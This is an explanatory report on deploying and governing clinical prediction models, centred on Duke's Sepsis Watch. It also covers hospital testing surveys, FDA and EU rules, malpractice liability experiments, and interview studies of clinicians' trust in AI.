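The clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care happened after someone recognised the illness. US hospitals must report how often they complete a *bundle*, a set of tests and treatments due within three and six hours. Staff at Duke often completed some of the items but missed the follow-up. The team therefore designed most of the software to track treatment once a physician had confirmed sepsis, with the neural network as one component. Data scientists working from the records alone might have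 built a better predictor without solving the main problem.

Clinicians also decided what the model would learn to predict by choosing the thresholds and time windows that count as sepsis. They kept these close to SEP-1, the definition hospitals use for quality reporting. Sendak and colleagues report that 6.5% of adults who came to Duke's emergency department between March and August 2018 had sepsis by these criteria. That is more than twice the share identified by any one of the three official definitions at Mass General Brigham. The patients differ, but Duke's criteria are probably also broader, which means more patients to follow up.

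The clinicians did not want to send emergency physicians yet more alerts. They chose rapid-response nurses, who attend to deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, to watch the scores and call the physician about every patient who met the sepsis criteria or whom the model rated high-risk. The nurses could not diagnose sepsis or start treatment themselves.

Interface designers met these nurses repeatedly. They replaced the continuous risk score with cards coloured yellow, orange or red for low, medium or high risk, and black for patients who already met the criteria. At first, nurses could "snooze" a patient, which hid that patient from the display for 12 hours. The designers removed this function two months after launch so that every patient stayed visible. Nurses had also started keeping notes on a paper form, so the new version allowed longer comments on every patient and marked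 treatments that a physician had ordered but nobody had yet given.

Before launch, the tool ran silently for three months. The team matched the data fields again because some formats had changed, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases, each after a 72-hour delay, to check the alert threshold. They had instructions to contact the treating team if they saw a patient who needed immediate help. Fifty cases are enough to expose alerts that make no clinical sense, but too few to measure accuracy precisely. The positive predictive value at Duke's threshold was 20%. If 10 of 50 alerts are correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

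### The telephone calls

Sepsis Watch went live at noon on 5 November 2018, with a nurse who had helped design it as the first user. On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and the model rated about 7 others high-risk. In the four weeks before launch, the team had spent nearly a dozen hours a week building working relationships between the nurses and the emergency physicians, who had rarely dealt with each other. The lead statisticians mostly stayed in the background while clinicians promoted the tool to their colleagues. Nobody used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations to staff.

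Between January and April 2019, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. The nurses thought the model was accurate and better than the early warning score they had used before. The physicians trusted it less. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without receiving a call about them, and said many false alarms were for patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Another had noticed that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call came within an hour. If that physician was right about the pattern, the nurse was calling to report what the physician already suspected.

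Much of this disagreement may come from the different experiences nurses and physicians had with the model. The nurses watched it all day, saw patients it had flagged arrive in intensive care, and received figures on the programme's success. Physicians got calls in the middle of other work, often about patients already being treated. Several physicians asked for feedback on cases they had missed and the model had caught, which would have given them a fairer picture of its performance.

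Neither the physicians nor the nurses felt able to judge the model itself. Physicians sometimes asked why a patient who looked well was high-risk, and the nurse on the phone did not know. Some nurses felt uneasy about calling with so little information and waited until more results had appeared in the record. Waiting uses up some of the time that an early prediction gains, and Sandhu and colleagues treat it as a delay that training or a better workflow should remove. But four in five high-risk alerts were false, and waiting for a laboratory result is one of the few ways a nurse can tell which alerts to believe.

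The nurses worked out their own way of making the calls. They grouped patients from the same part of the department into one call, avoided shift changes, and asked whether it was a good time. They also read the patient's chart first and mentioned something from it, so the physician would know this was not a cold call. The designers had not planned this chart review, which meant that a second clinician checked each alert against the record before it reached the physician who could act on it.

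That check was limited because nurses who had never seen the patient did not feel entitled to argue with a physician who had. One said they accepted it if the physician was not worried about sepsis. The arrangement was therefore better suited to filtering out false alarms than to correcting a physician who wrongly dismissed a true one. Early on, some physicians feared that a recorded warning would expose them to a malpractice claim if they decided not to treat.

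Physicians complained about the interruptions but admitted they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring a call if the physician had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment. The findings come from 15 volunteers at one hospital, four of whom had helped develop the programme, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong between two professions than of how common each problem is.

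### The work that Duke's reports left out

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe the Duke nurses' work as "repair". They argue that a new system disrupts the way people already work together, and that somebody has to mend this before the system is useful. The nurses now prompted senior physicians about diagnosis, and they had to manage this reversal of the usual hierarchy. They put effort into being brief, friendly and hard to refuse. Elish and Watkins call this emotional labour, which hospitals often neither notice nor reward. In Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with one of the nurse practitioners involved, Elish describes how the nurses drew on their knowledge of colleagues' schedules.

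The weekly reports to Duke's governance committee tracked how many new patients appeared on the display, how long each waited for a decision, and how many received the bundle on time. They did not measure the hours nurses spent reading charts, the calls that went unanswered, or the strain of making those calls. A hospital that planned its staffing from these reports would underestimate the staff it needed.

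It also matters when other hospitals adopt the tool. Valan and colleagues later tested the model in four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Such a test can show whether the scores are accurate for new patients, but Summa would still need nurses who can use a score to start a conversation.

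The evidence that Sepsis Watch improved care is less certain than its reputation suggests. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary results that a Duke manager presented at a conference. Staff completed the bundle for an average of 28% of patients with sepsis from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and for 63% in the next two quarters. The difference is large, but an average over almost three years would hide any improvement already under way. Between March and August 2018, before the launch, about 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and a blood culture within three hours. This standard is easier to meet than the full bundle, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the 51% suggests that earlier care was not uniformly poor.

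Even a real improvement might not come from the model. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the calls helped simply by reminding physicians about sepsis, according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining the nurses upstairs looking down and waiting for the phone to ring. According to MedPath, Duke registered its evaluation as a single-group trial. That design cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of a daily phone call from a well-informed nurse.

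### Cost, drift and withdrawal

Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full-time for a year. The estimate excludes work by graduate students, medical students and clinical fellows. An earlier, much simpler linear regression model at Duke had cost about $220,000. Some of the investment in Sepsis Watch went into data connections that later projects could reuse, but the team also needed a new full-time post to work with front-line staff, which is a recurring expense.

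The innovation team normally handed a pilot over to an operational department after 12 months. It kept this one, on the principle "we built it, we own it", because a model's performance can deteriorate even if no one changes the model. The AI specialists set up a page with daily and weekly counts and averages of the inputs and outputs, and displayed the live tool on a large screen in their office. If the average lactate value doubled overnight, they would see the change quickly, but they would still have to ask the laboratory whether its units had changed or the patients were sicker.

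Monitoring accuracy is harder than monitoring inputs once clinicians act on the alerts. Suppose the model flags a patient for sepsis, the physician gives antibiotics, and the patient never meets the sepsis criteria. The record looks the same whether the alert was false or the treatment worked. As alerts prompt more early treatment, a useful model can appear to be getting worse. If AI specialists retrain it on those records, it may stop flagging patients like those it helped.

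Duke made some plans for switching the tool off. Before launch, the clinical team registered its outcomes, set goals for improvement and discussed stopping if the hospital missed them. A safety board of clinical researchers oversaw the pilot, although one member was the chief nursing officer. Clinicians also helped to write a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, in the style of a drug label. It lists two grounds for discontinuing use: staff concerns about how colleagues are using the model, and a fall in performance because the data or the patients have changed. The sheet sets no threshold for that fall, so the committee can use its judgement but can also keep postponing the decision.

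Few detailed accounts describe a hospital withdrawing a model. The best-known case is Epic's first sepsis model. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that it sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals switched it off. At least 100 organisations still used that version in August 2025. Some of them may have tested it locally and found that it performed better there, as it did at some other sites.

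### Formal reviews at Duke, Stanford and elsewhere

Duke has since moved from a committee for one tool to ABCDS Oversight, a standing review of all its clinical algorithms. A model passes through development, silent evaluation, a test of effectiveness in limited use, and general deployment. Reviewers must approve it before it enters each new stage. Stanford's FURM assessment, named for "fair, useful and reliable models", puts more weight on whether the hospital should pursue a model at all. Stanford's data scientists combine an ethical review with simulations of how much the model could help and projections of what it would cost to sustain. The Health AI Partnership, which Duke helped to found, interviewed staff across many US health systems and mapped the decision points, from choosing a problem to updating or decommissioning the tool.

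The two processes differ mainly in when they are most likely to stop a bad project. Duke's stages are good at catching a model that fails on live data. A Stanford assessment may halt an accurate model before anyone connects it, for example because the hospital has too few staff to act on its output. Sepsis Watch shows the need for both, since its designers had to limit alerts to what one nurse could handle.

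Two published audits show how much work a single item on such a checklist, the test for bias, can take. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes how a Stanford team tested a model that identifies hospital patients who might benefit from advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want if they became gravely ill. Patient records don't show who needs that conversation, so the auditors asked clinicians. They collected 409 usable judgements, but had only 225 patients after linking the judgements to predictions and patient details.

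The model flagged 85 patients, and clinicians agreed with 80% of those flags overall, but with only 29% of the flags for Hispanic or Latino patients whose recorded race was "Other". The auditors could reach no conclusion about many other groups because they had fewer than 10 patients to calculate from. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that it had tested this model for bias without knowing how well the model works for most of its minority groups.

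*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how the University of California Davis health system tested a model it had built to predict who will need emergency or unplanned hospital care in the next 12 months. The team collected a year of data, waited another year for the outcomes, and compared predicted with actual events by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. This method is slower, but clinicians do not have to label cases, and the sample can be much larger. However, unplanned visits are a poor measure of need if people in some neighbourhoods avoid hospital when they are ill, and clinicians and care managers are more likely than data scientists to know whether this happens.

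Hospitals usually publish these accounts about their own processes, often written by the people who run them. The accounts report how many steps a review has and what it found, but seldom whether it reduced harm to patients. An older National Academies publication found sparse evidence that AI tools in use had improved care or outcomes, and there is even less evidence about governance. The University of California San Diego did measure deaths before and after it launched its sepsis model. In Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), one of the researchers put the difference at about 60 lives a year. But that comparison covers the whole programme, and nobody knows how many of those patients would have died if the hospital had skipped its silent trial.

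### How many hospitals test their models

Duke and Stanford are unusual. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed US hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. Predictive models were in use at 65% of hospitals (1,696, according to MedTech Dive). Of these hospitals, 79% had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Only 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias. So clinicians in about 660 hospitals were receiving predictions from models that had not been tested for accuracy on local patients.

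The 2024 survey shows more testing. The first row below comes from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, analysts at the US health department. The other rows come from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, whose 2023 figures differ slightly from those of Nong and colleagues.

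| Share of US hospitals | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI within the record system | 66% | 71% |
| Of users, tested most or all models for accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% |
| Of users, tested most or all models for bias | 45% | 56.9% |
| Monitored models after launch | – | 58.1% |

These changes are encouraging for a single year, but they are self-reported, and the survey question can be interpreted broadly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used the same survey, reports that respondents gave the proportion of their models that had been evaluated with data from "their hospital or health system". A small hospital can therefore answer yes because its parent organisation tested the model at a large teaching hospital elsewhere. Respondents could also count either a nine-hospital silent trial or a spreadsheet of 30 charts as a test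 for accuracy.

Resources account for much of the difference between hospitals. In 2024, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a health system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, according to Healthcare Dive. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* reports use at 90% of hospitals with the leading electronic health record vendor and 50% of those with other vendors. Size and location explain part of these gaps, but *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* still reports a 26.8 percentage point lead for system members after adjusting for such characteristics.

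Nong and colleagues found more local evaluation at hospitals that built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a health system. This makes sense because hospitals that can build a model already employ people who can test one, while those that buy a model because they lack such staff are the least able to find out whether it works. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong and colleagues also suggest that some hospitals underestimate the possible harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe that nobody requires testing.

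The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that patients at rural and independent hospitals can receive worse care if those hospitals fall behind in technology. That depends on whether the technology works, and a hospital that never bought Epic's first sepsis model probably lost little. The danger may be greater at hospitals that turn on a model without the resources to check it.

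### Who should do the checking

Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, has called on hospitals to review their technology rigorously, as *Breaking News* (2025) reports. The best argument for each hospital testing what it uses is how much results vary from place to place. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital, using records from Maryland and Florida. A US government model performed poorly as supplied, but retraining it on local data made it more accurate and less biased. Results also differed widely between hospitals.

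But many hospitals could not produce a reliable answer even with a good statistician. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year, 2% of them with sepsis, has 60 cases after a full year. If the model catches 36 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 48% to 72%. If the cases are split by ethnic group, the numbers soon become as small as those from which the Stanford auditors could not draw conclusions.

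Vendors have far more data and know how their models work. About 80% of hospitals that use predictive AI have models from their health record vendor, so one careful test by a vendor could protect many patients. A federal rule from the Biden administration required vendors of certified record systems to give customers the information they need to evaluate AI tools. But vendors have an interest in good results, and even an honest evaluation can mislead, as Epic's choice of outcome for its original model showed.

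A third option is for shared assurance bodies, which are independent laboratories, to test models for many hospitals at once. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large health systems and technology companies, has promoted a national network of them. This would give small hospitals access to expertise and large samples. The main objections are that institutions that build and sell models could end up judging their own products or their competitors', and that test results may be less relevant to a hospital whose patients differ from the laboratory's.

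Laboratory testing is also difficult for models such as Epic's revised one, which differ between hospitals because they are trained locally. A laboratory could test whether Epic's method usually produces a good model, but not whether a particular hospital's model is good. Such tests also would not have shown that Duke's nurses waited for more results before calling, or that physicians resented calls about patients they were already treating.

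Dividing the checking by task seems more sensible than giving all of it to one party. Vendors and shared laboratories can test accuracy across many sites and in small patient groups, where pooled data help most. Each hospital still has to confirm that its own data reach the model correctly, choose a threshold its staff can cope with, and watch what happens after launch. A small hospital could do this with a modest silent trial and regular chart reviews by a nurse and a physician, which would take far less than 8,000 hours. Whether that would be enough is unknown, because no one has yet compared patient harm between hospitals that rely on outside testing and hospitals that do their own.

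## Law, official guidance and liability studies: what the clinician must check

US and European law already assign some responsibility for checking clinical AI. In the United States, a tool can avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if clinicians can check its advice themselves, and hospitals must look for discrimination in the tools they use. From 2028, the European Union will require hospitals to assign trained people to oversee medical AI. If a patient is harmed, malpractice liability depends on whether the clinician acted as a competent colleague would have. All these rules rely on clinicians being able to recognise bad advice, but they differ in how much help others must give clinicians.

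### When decision support counts as a medical device

The FDA oversees medical devices, which include much diagnostic software. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption, which has four conditions:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
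2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition describes the clinician's job. For software to meet it, the FDA recommends that developers identify the input data in plain language, summarise how they built the algorithm, describe the patients whose data they used, and report the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected values.

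Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail the fourth condition can require. Both tools rank approved treatments using outcomes from a database of clinical studies. The first, for cancer, meets the condition because it gives the oncologist the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The second, for depression, lists its inputs but does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so the FDA considers it a device.

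An oncologist with enough time could read the studies and disagree with the ranking. With a prediction model, the clinician has nothing comparable to read and must take the validation results on trust. The pneumonia network with the hidden asthma error had the best test results, so a description of the kind the FDA recommends might well have reassured a clinician about it.

The fourth condition also depends on what the developer intends, which may differ from what clinicians do. A developer could put all the recommended information on a page that busy physicians never open. The FDA mentions usability testing, but says only that developers may need it "in some cases".

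The FDA recognises that some clinicians have no time to review anything. In its view, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, partly because automation bias increases when people must act fast. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that estimates future cardiovascular risk from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA intends to oversee. Software that detects sepsis from patient information and alerts a clinician is also a device, and this description seems to fit the tools in San Diego and at Duke. The guidance is not binding, and a tool can count as a device without the FDA having reviewed it.

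The January 2026 revision is more permissive than the 2022 version about software that gives one recommendation instead of a list, according to *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* by the consultancy Hardian Health. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a tool that names a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. But the physician is supposed to check whether the alternatives really are improbable, and a list at least reminds the physician that they exist.

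The revision also moved urgency from the third condition of the test to the fourth. According to National Law Review, the FDA added language to the fourth condition saying that it considers both the time pressure on the clinician and how automated the software is. On 29 January, the agency corrected the guidance it had issued on 6 January, deleting a leftover reference to urgency from its discussion of the third condition.

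Under this approach, the FDA concentrates on tools whose users have the least time to check them, and leaves clinicians to check much of the less urgent advice. That is reasonable if clinicians use the extra time to do so, but experiments have found that they can miss wrong advice even without time pressure.

### What record vendors have to disclose

Clinicians can review the basis of a prediction only if somebody tells them what it is. A federal rule required vendors of certified electronic records, which more than 96% of hospitals use, to provide this information. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covered predictive tools that vendors supplied as part of those records.

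According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors had to state by the end of 2024 who developed and funded the tool, its purpose and out-of-scope uses, what data the developer used to train and test it, and whether it used particular demographic data. They had to write this information in plain language and let users reach it from the record system. Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule* reports that the government expected clinicians to use the information to assess whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

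The government has since decided to drop these duties. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes all disclosure requirements for decision support from 28 December 2026. It also ends the requirement for vendors to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The responsible agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and removed only 14, but it went ahead with this change.

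ONC justified the proposal partly by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked the agency to keep the requirements. An AI specialist deciding whether to buy or test a model needs a description of its training data. That description could protect patients even if no clinician ever read it at the bedside, and ONC may be right that few nurses or physicians would consult it during a shift. The requirements had also been in force for less than two years, which is little time to demonstrate a benefit.

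Hospitals can still ask for the information in their contracts. A large health system can probably insist on it, while a small independent hospital has less bargaining power. Vendors have another reason to provide it, because software that doesn't show the basis for its recommendations may fail the FDA's fourth condition. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers of predictive tools to consider their remaining obligations under contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law.

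### The duty to look for discrimination

US hospitals and physicians' practices that receive federal money must not discriminate through the tools they use to support clinical decisions. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these tools to include any automated or non-automated method, so both neural networks and paper scoring charts count.

Since May 2025, the rule (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2024) has also required these organisations to make continuing reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each such tool, they must also make continuing reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. San Diego's sepsis model uses age and sex, so both duties would apply to it. The rule does not forbid these inputs, which may be medically relevant.

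A clinician can judge whether there is a good medical reason for a model to use age. Checking whether the model misses more cases in older women requires an AI specialist and enough patients. Much of Stanford's audit of its own model was inconclusive because it had too few patients. The first duty is also harder to meet now that the disclosure rule has ended and vendors no longer have to list the demographic data their tools use.

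The duty to identify risky tools does not cover a model that uses none of the listed inputs, although the general ban on discrimination does. Such a model can still perform worse for one group, for example because its training records reflect that group's poorer access to care.

It is also unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions, including those on decision support, remain in force. In July 2026, HHS, the US health department, ended *disparate-impact* liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. This liability had applied to practices that harm one racial group more than another without intent to discriminate. The decision-support rule rests on a different law, but that law borrows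 its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. Most harm from a biased model is presumably unintended, so the change could matter a great deal. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare in September 2025. It covers governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The two organizations recommend that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool and monitor it after launch, more closely where the risk is higher.

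The guidance is voluntary. Hospitals can ignore it without losing their accreditation, and it creates no new legal duties for clinicians. A patient's lawyer might still cite it in court as evidence of what a careful hospital does, and the Joint Commission could later turn parts of it into accreditation standards.

### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

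- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires a hospital, as deployer, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, keep automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the supplier if a serious risk appears.

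AI that is itself a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. These duties were due to apply to such devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

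The FDA's fourth condition concerns the information a clinician receives, while Article 26 also concerns the clinician's position at work. A European hospital that copied Duke's arrangement would have to consider whether nurses who felt unable to argue with a physician had enough authority to oversee the system. The article's reference to "support" implies that the hospital would also have to give them time for the task.

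Article 14 offers less protection against errors that no user can see. Training can make a physician aware of automation bias, but the physician still won't know which of today's 20 scores is wrong. The Act relies on the supplier's testing and the hospital's monitoring to find those errors.

### Who is liable when the advice or the clinician is wrong

In a US malpractice case, an injured patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care, which is what a competent professional would have done in the same situation, and that this caused the injury. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how this test would apply to AI advice, depending on whether the advice is right, whether the physician follows it, and whether it matches standard care.

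| Advice | Physician | Injury | If the advice matched standard care | If the advice departed from standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | No | No liability | No liability |
| Right | Rejects | Yes | Liability | No liability |
| Wrong | Follows | Yes | No liability | Liability |
| Wrong | Rejects | No | No liability | No liability |

Suppose a model recommends an unusually high dose of a drug. If the model is right and the physician gives the standard dose, the patient may suffer, but the physician probably hasn't been negligent. If the model is wrong and the physician follows it, the physician is probably liable. Whether the model is right or wrong, a physician who gives standard care probably avoids liability.

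Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the law therefore encourages physicians to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. This limits the harm from bad advice but also the benefit of good advice, since a model can improve a decision only by changing it. They noted that the standard of care may change if using AI becomes normal practice. A physician might then have to explain why they ignored the AI.

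This legal analysis covers how courts would probably reason, but juries might see things differently. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an online experiment with 2,000 US adults chosen to represent the population. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a physician accepted or rejected the recommendation. The patient was harmed in all four, and participants judged the physician's decision.

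When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. Physicians gained no similar protection by rejecting advice to give nonstandard care and giving standard care instead. This is less favourable to cautious physicians than the legal analysis predicts. Participants apparently treated the system's advice as some evidence of what a reasonable physician would do, even when the advice was nonstandard.

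Every scenario included an AI system, so the experiment cannot show whether accepting its advice protects a physician or rejecting it creates an extra risk. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) included a scenario without AI for comparison in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and to decide whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

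| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

In this experiment, the radiologist's legal risk increased when the AI found what the radiologist had missed. Compared with no AI, the share siding with the patient rose by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. Agreement between the AI and the radiologist made no statistically significant difference.

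Two other groups were also told how often the AI was wrong. Fewer people in these groups sided with the patient, but while the difference was clear for the brain bleed, it was not statistically significant for lung cancer. A physician defending a decision to dismiss a sepsis alert would therefore want the jury to know how many such alerts are false, but many hospitals have never calculated this for their own patients.

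These results give some support to the Duke physicians' fear that a recorded warning could be used against them. But mock verdicts may differ from court decisions, because the participants judged short written stories alone, without hearing expert witnesses, receiving a judge's instructions or discussing the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end without a jury verdict, although lawyers' guesses about what juries would decide affect settlements.

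Few court decisions concern clinicians who followed or rejected a prediction model. One of the closest cases, *Lowe v. Cerner*, involved ordinary software for entering medical orders. A patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and the claim was that the software's design had led to an order for continuous oxygen monitoring being scheduled wrongly. In 2022, a US appeals court overturned a ruling in the vendor's favour and sent the case back. The decision shows that a claim over confusing software can proceed against its maker, but it does not settle how a court would treat a wrong risk score.

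### Whether the clinician should have final responsibility

One argument for giving clinicians final responsibility is that it gives them a reason to look for facts missing from the record before they accept an AI score. Another is that the patient has an identifiable person to question, which is easier than working out which company or committee caused an error. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US physicians, took this side in 2024, saying that physicians remain accountable for how they use AI.

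Final responsibility also gives physicians authority. If a hospital wants staff to follow a model to save money or meet a target, a physician who must answer for the result has good grounds to refuse.

The opposing case is that the clinician may get the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have found. Elish, who also studied the Duke nurses, calls this a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

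The problem is clearest when a model gives no warning. Suppose Michigan had copied Emory's much higher alert threshold for Epic's revised sepsis model. The model would have missed more patients, and for those patients physicians would have had no recommendation to review and no sign that the threshold was wrong. They would still have had to recognise sepsis themselves, as they did before the model existed, but they could not have corrected the threshold. Holding only physicians responsible would also give the hospital and the vendor less reason to test it.

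The objection is much weaker when the error is visible. If a tool suggests penicillin for a patient whose chart records a severe penicillin allergy, the physician who prescribes it has skipped an ordinary check, and the software's mistake does little to excuse that.

It therefore seems fairer to hold each party responsible for the errors it could reasonably have found. The clinician would answer for ignoring the chart or the patient, the hospital for setting a bad threshold or failing to test the model locally, and the vendor for defects in the model and misleading accuracy claims. The main drawback is that patients might have to sue three parties that blame one another. They would also need to know which version of the model was running, what data it received and what the clinician saw on the screen. If the hospital did not keep those records, the claim could be almost impossible to prove.

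## Interviews and fieldwork: what clinicians say makes them trust a model

The law expects clinicians to recognise bad advice, so it matters what they say they need before relying on a model. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, 2025) reviews 27 studies of this question published between January 2020 and November 2024. Most used interviews with clinicians, and Tun sorted the answers into eight themes.

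| Theme | Raises trust | Lowers trust |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Earlier use of the system, randomised trials | Opaque algorithms, unclear recommendations |
| Training | Experience with the system | Too little teaching about what it does |
| Usability | Watching how it behaves, colleagues' endorsement | Disrupted work, a perceived threat to autonomy |
| Reliability | Fit with clinical judgement, less work | Doubts about accuracy |
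| Validation | Sound development methods | Little testing elsewhere |
| Ethics | Credible developers who consult users | Liability, fear of errors |
| Human-centred design | Recommendations that users can interpret | Fear of dehumanised care |
| Customisation and control | Being able to adjust the system and ask questions | Bias, fear of losing jobs |

This is a useful checklist, but a hospital can't use it to decide where to start, because Tun did not measure how much each theme matters. Tun also sorts some items oddly, placing randomised trials under transparency and colleagues' endorsement under usability. The evidence from the 27 studies is not fully independent, because three concern the same blood-transfusion calculator, and two of those each had 119 participants, who were probably the same people.

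### Imagined tools and tools in use

Many clinicians surveyed about AI have never used it at work. *Optimistic and ambivalent attitudes toward clinical artificial intelligence* reports a survey of 260 health professionals, about half physicians and half nurses, of whom only 24.6% said they used AI-based systems at work. Such surveys mostly measure expectations, which may change once a tool starts interrupting clinicians' work.

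In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, 23 UK clinicians discussed software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They did not trust the software they already had, but they welcomed future AI for the same task. They cared less about whether a future tool could explain its answers if they could trust it to be accurate.

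Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues (2022), in *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition*, asked 15 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's health system about a sepsis alert that did not yet exist. The clinicians wanted an unobtrusive message with a clear next step and a specific probability, such as an 80% chance of septic shock within 24 hours. Most sepsis alerts in use are false alarms, so a tool that warned only at probabilities that high would miss many patients. The clinicians were much less enthusiastic about alerts they had used, and one described dismissing them just to clear the screen.

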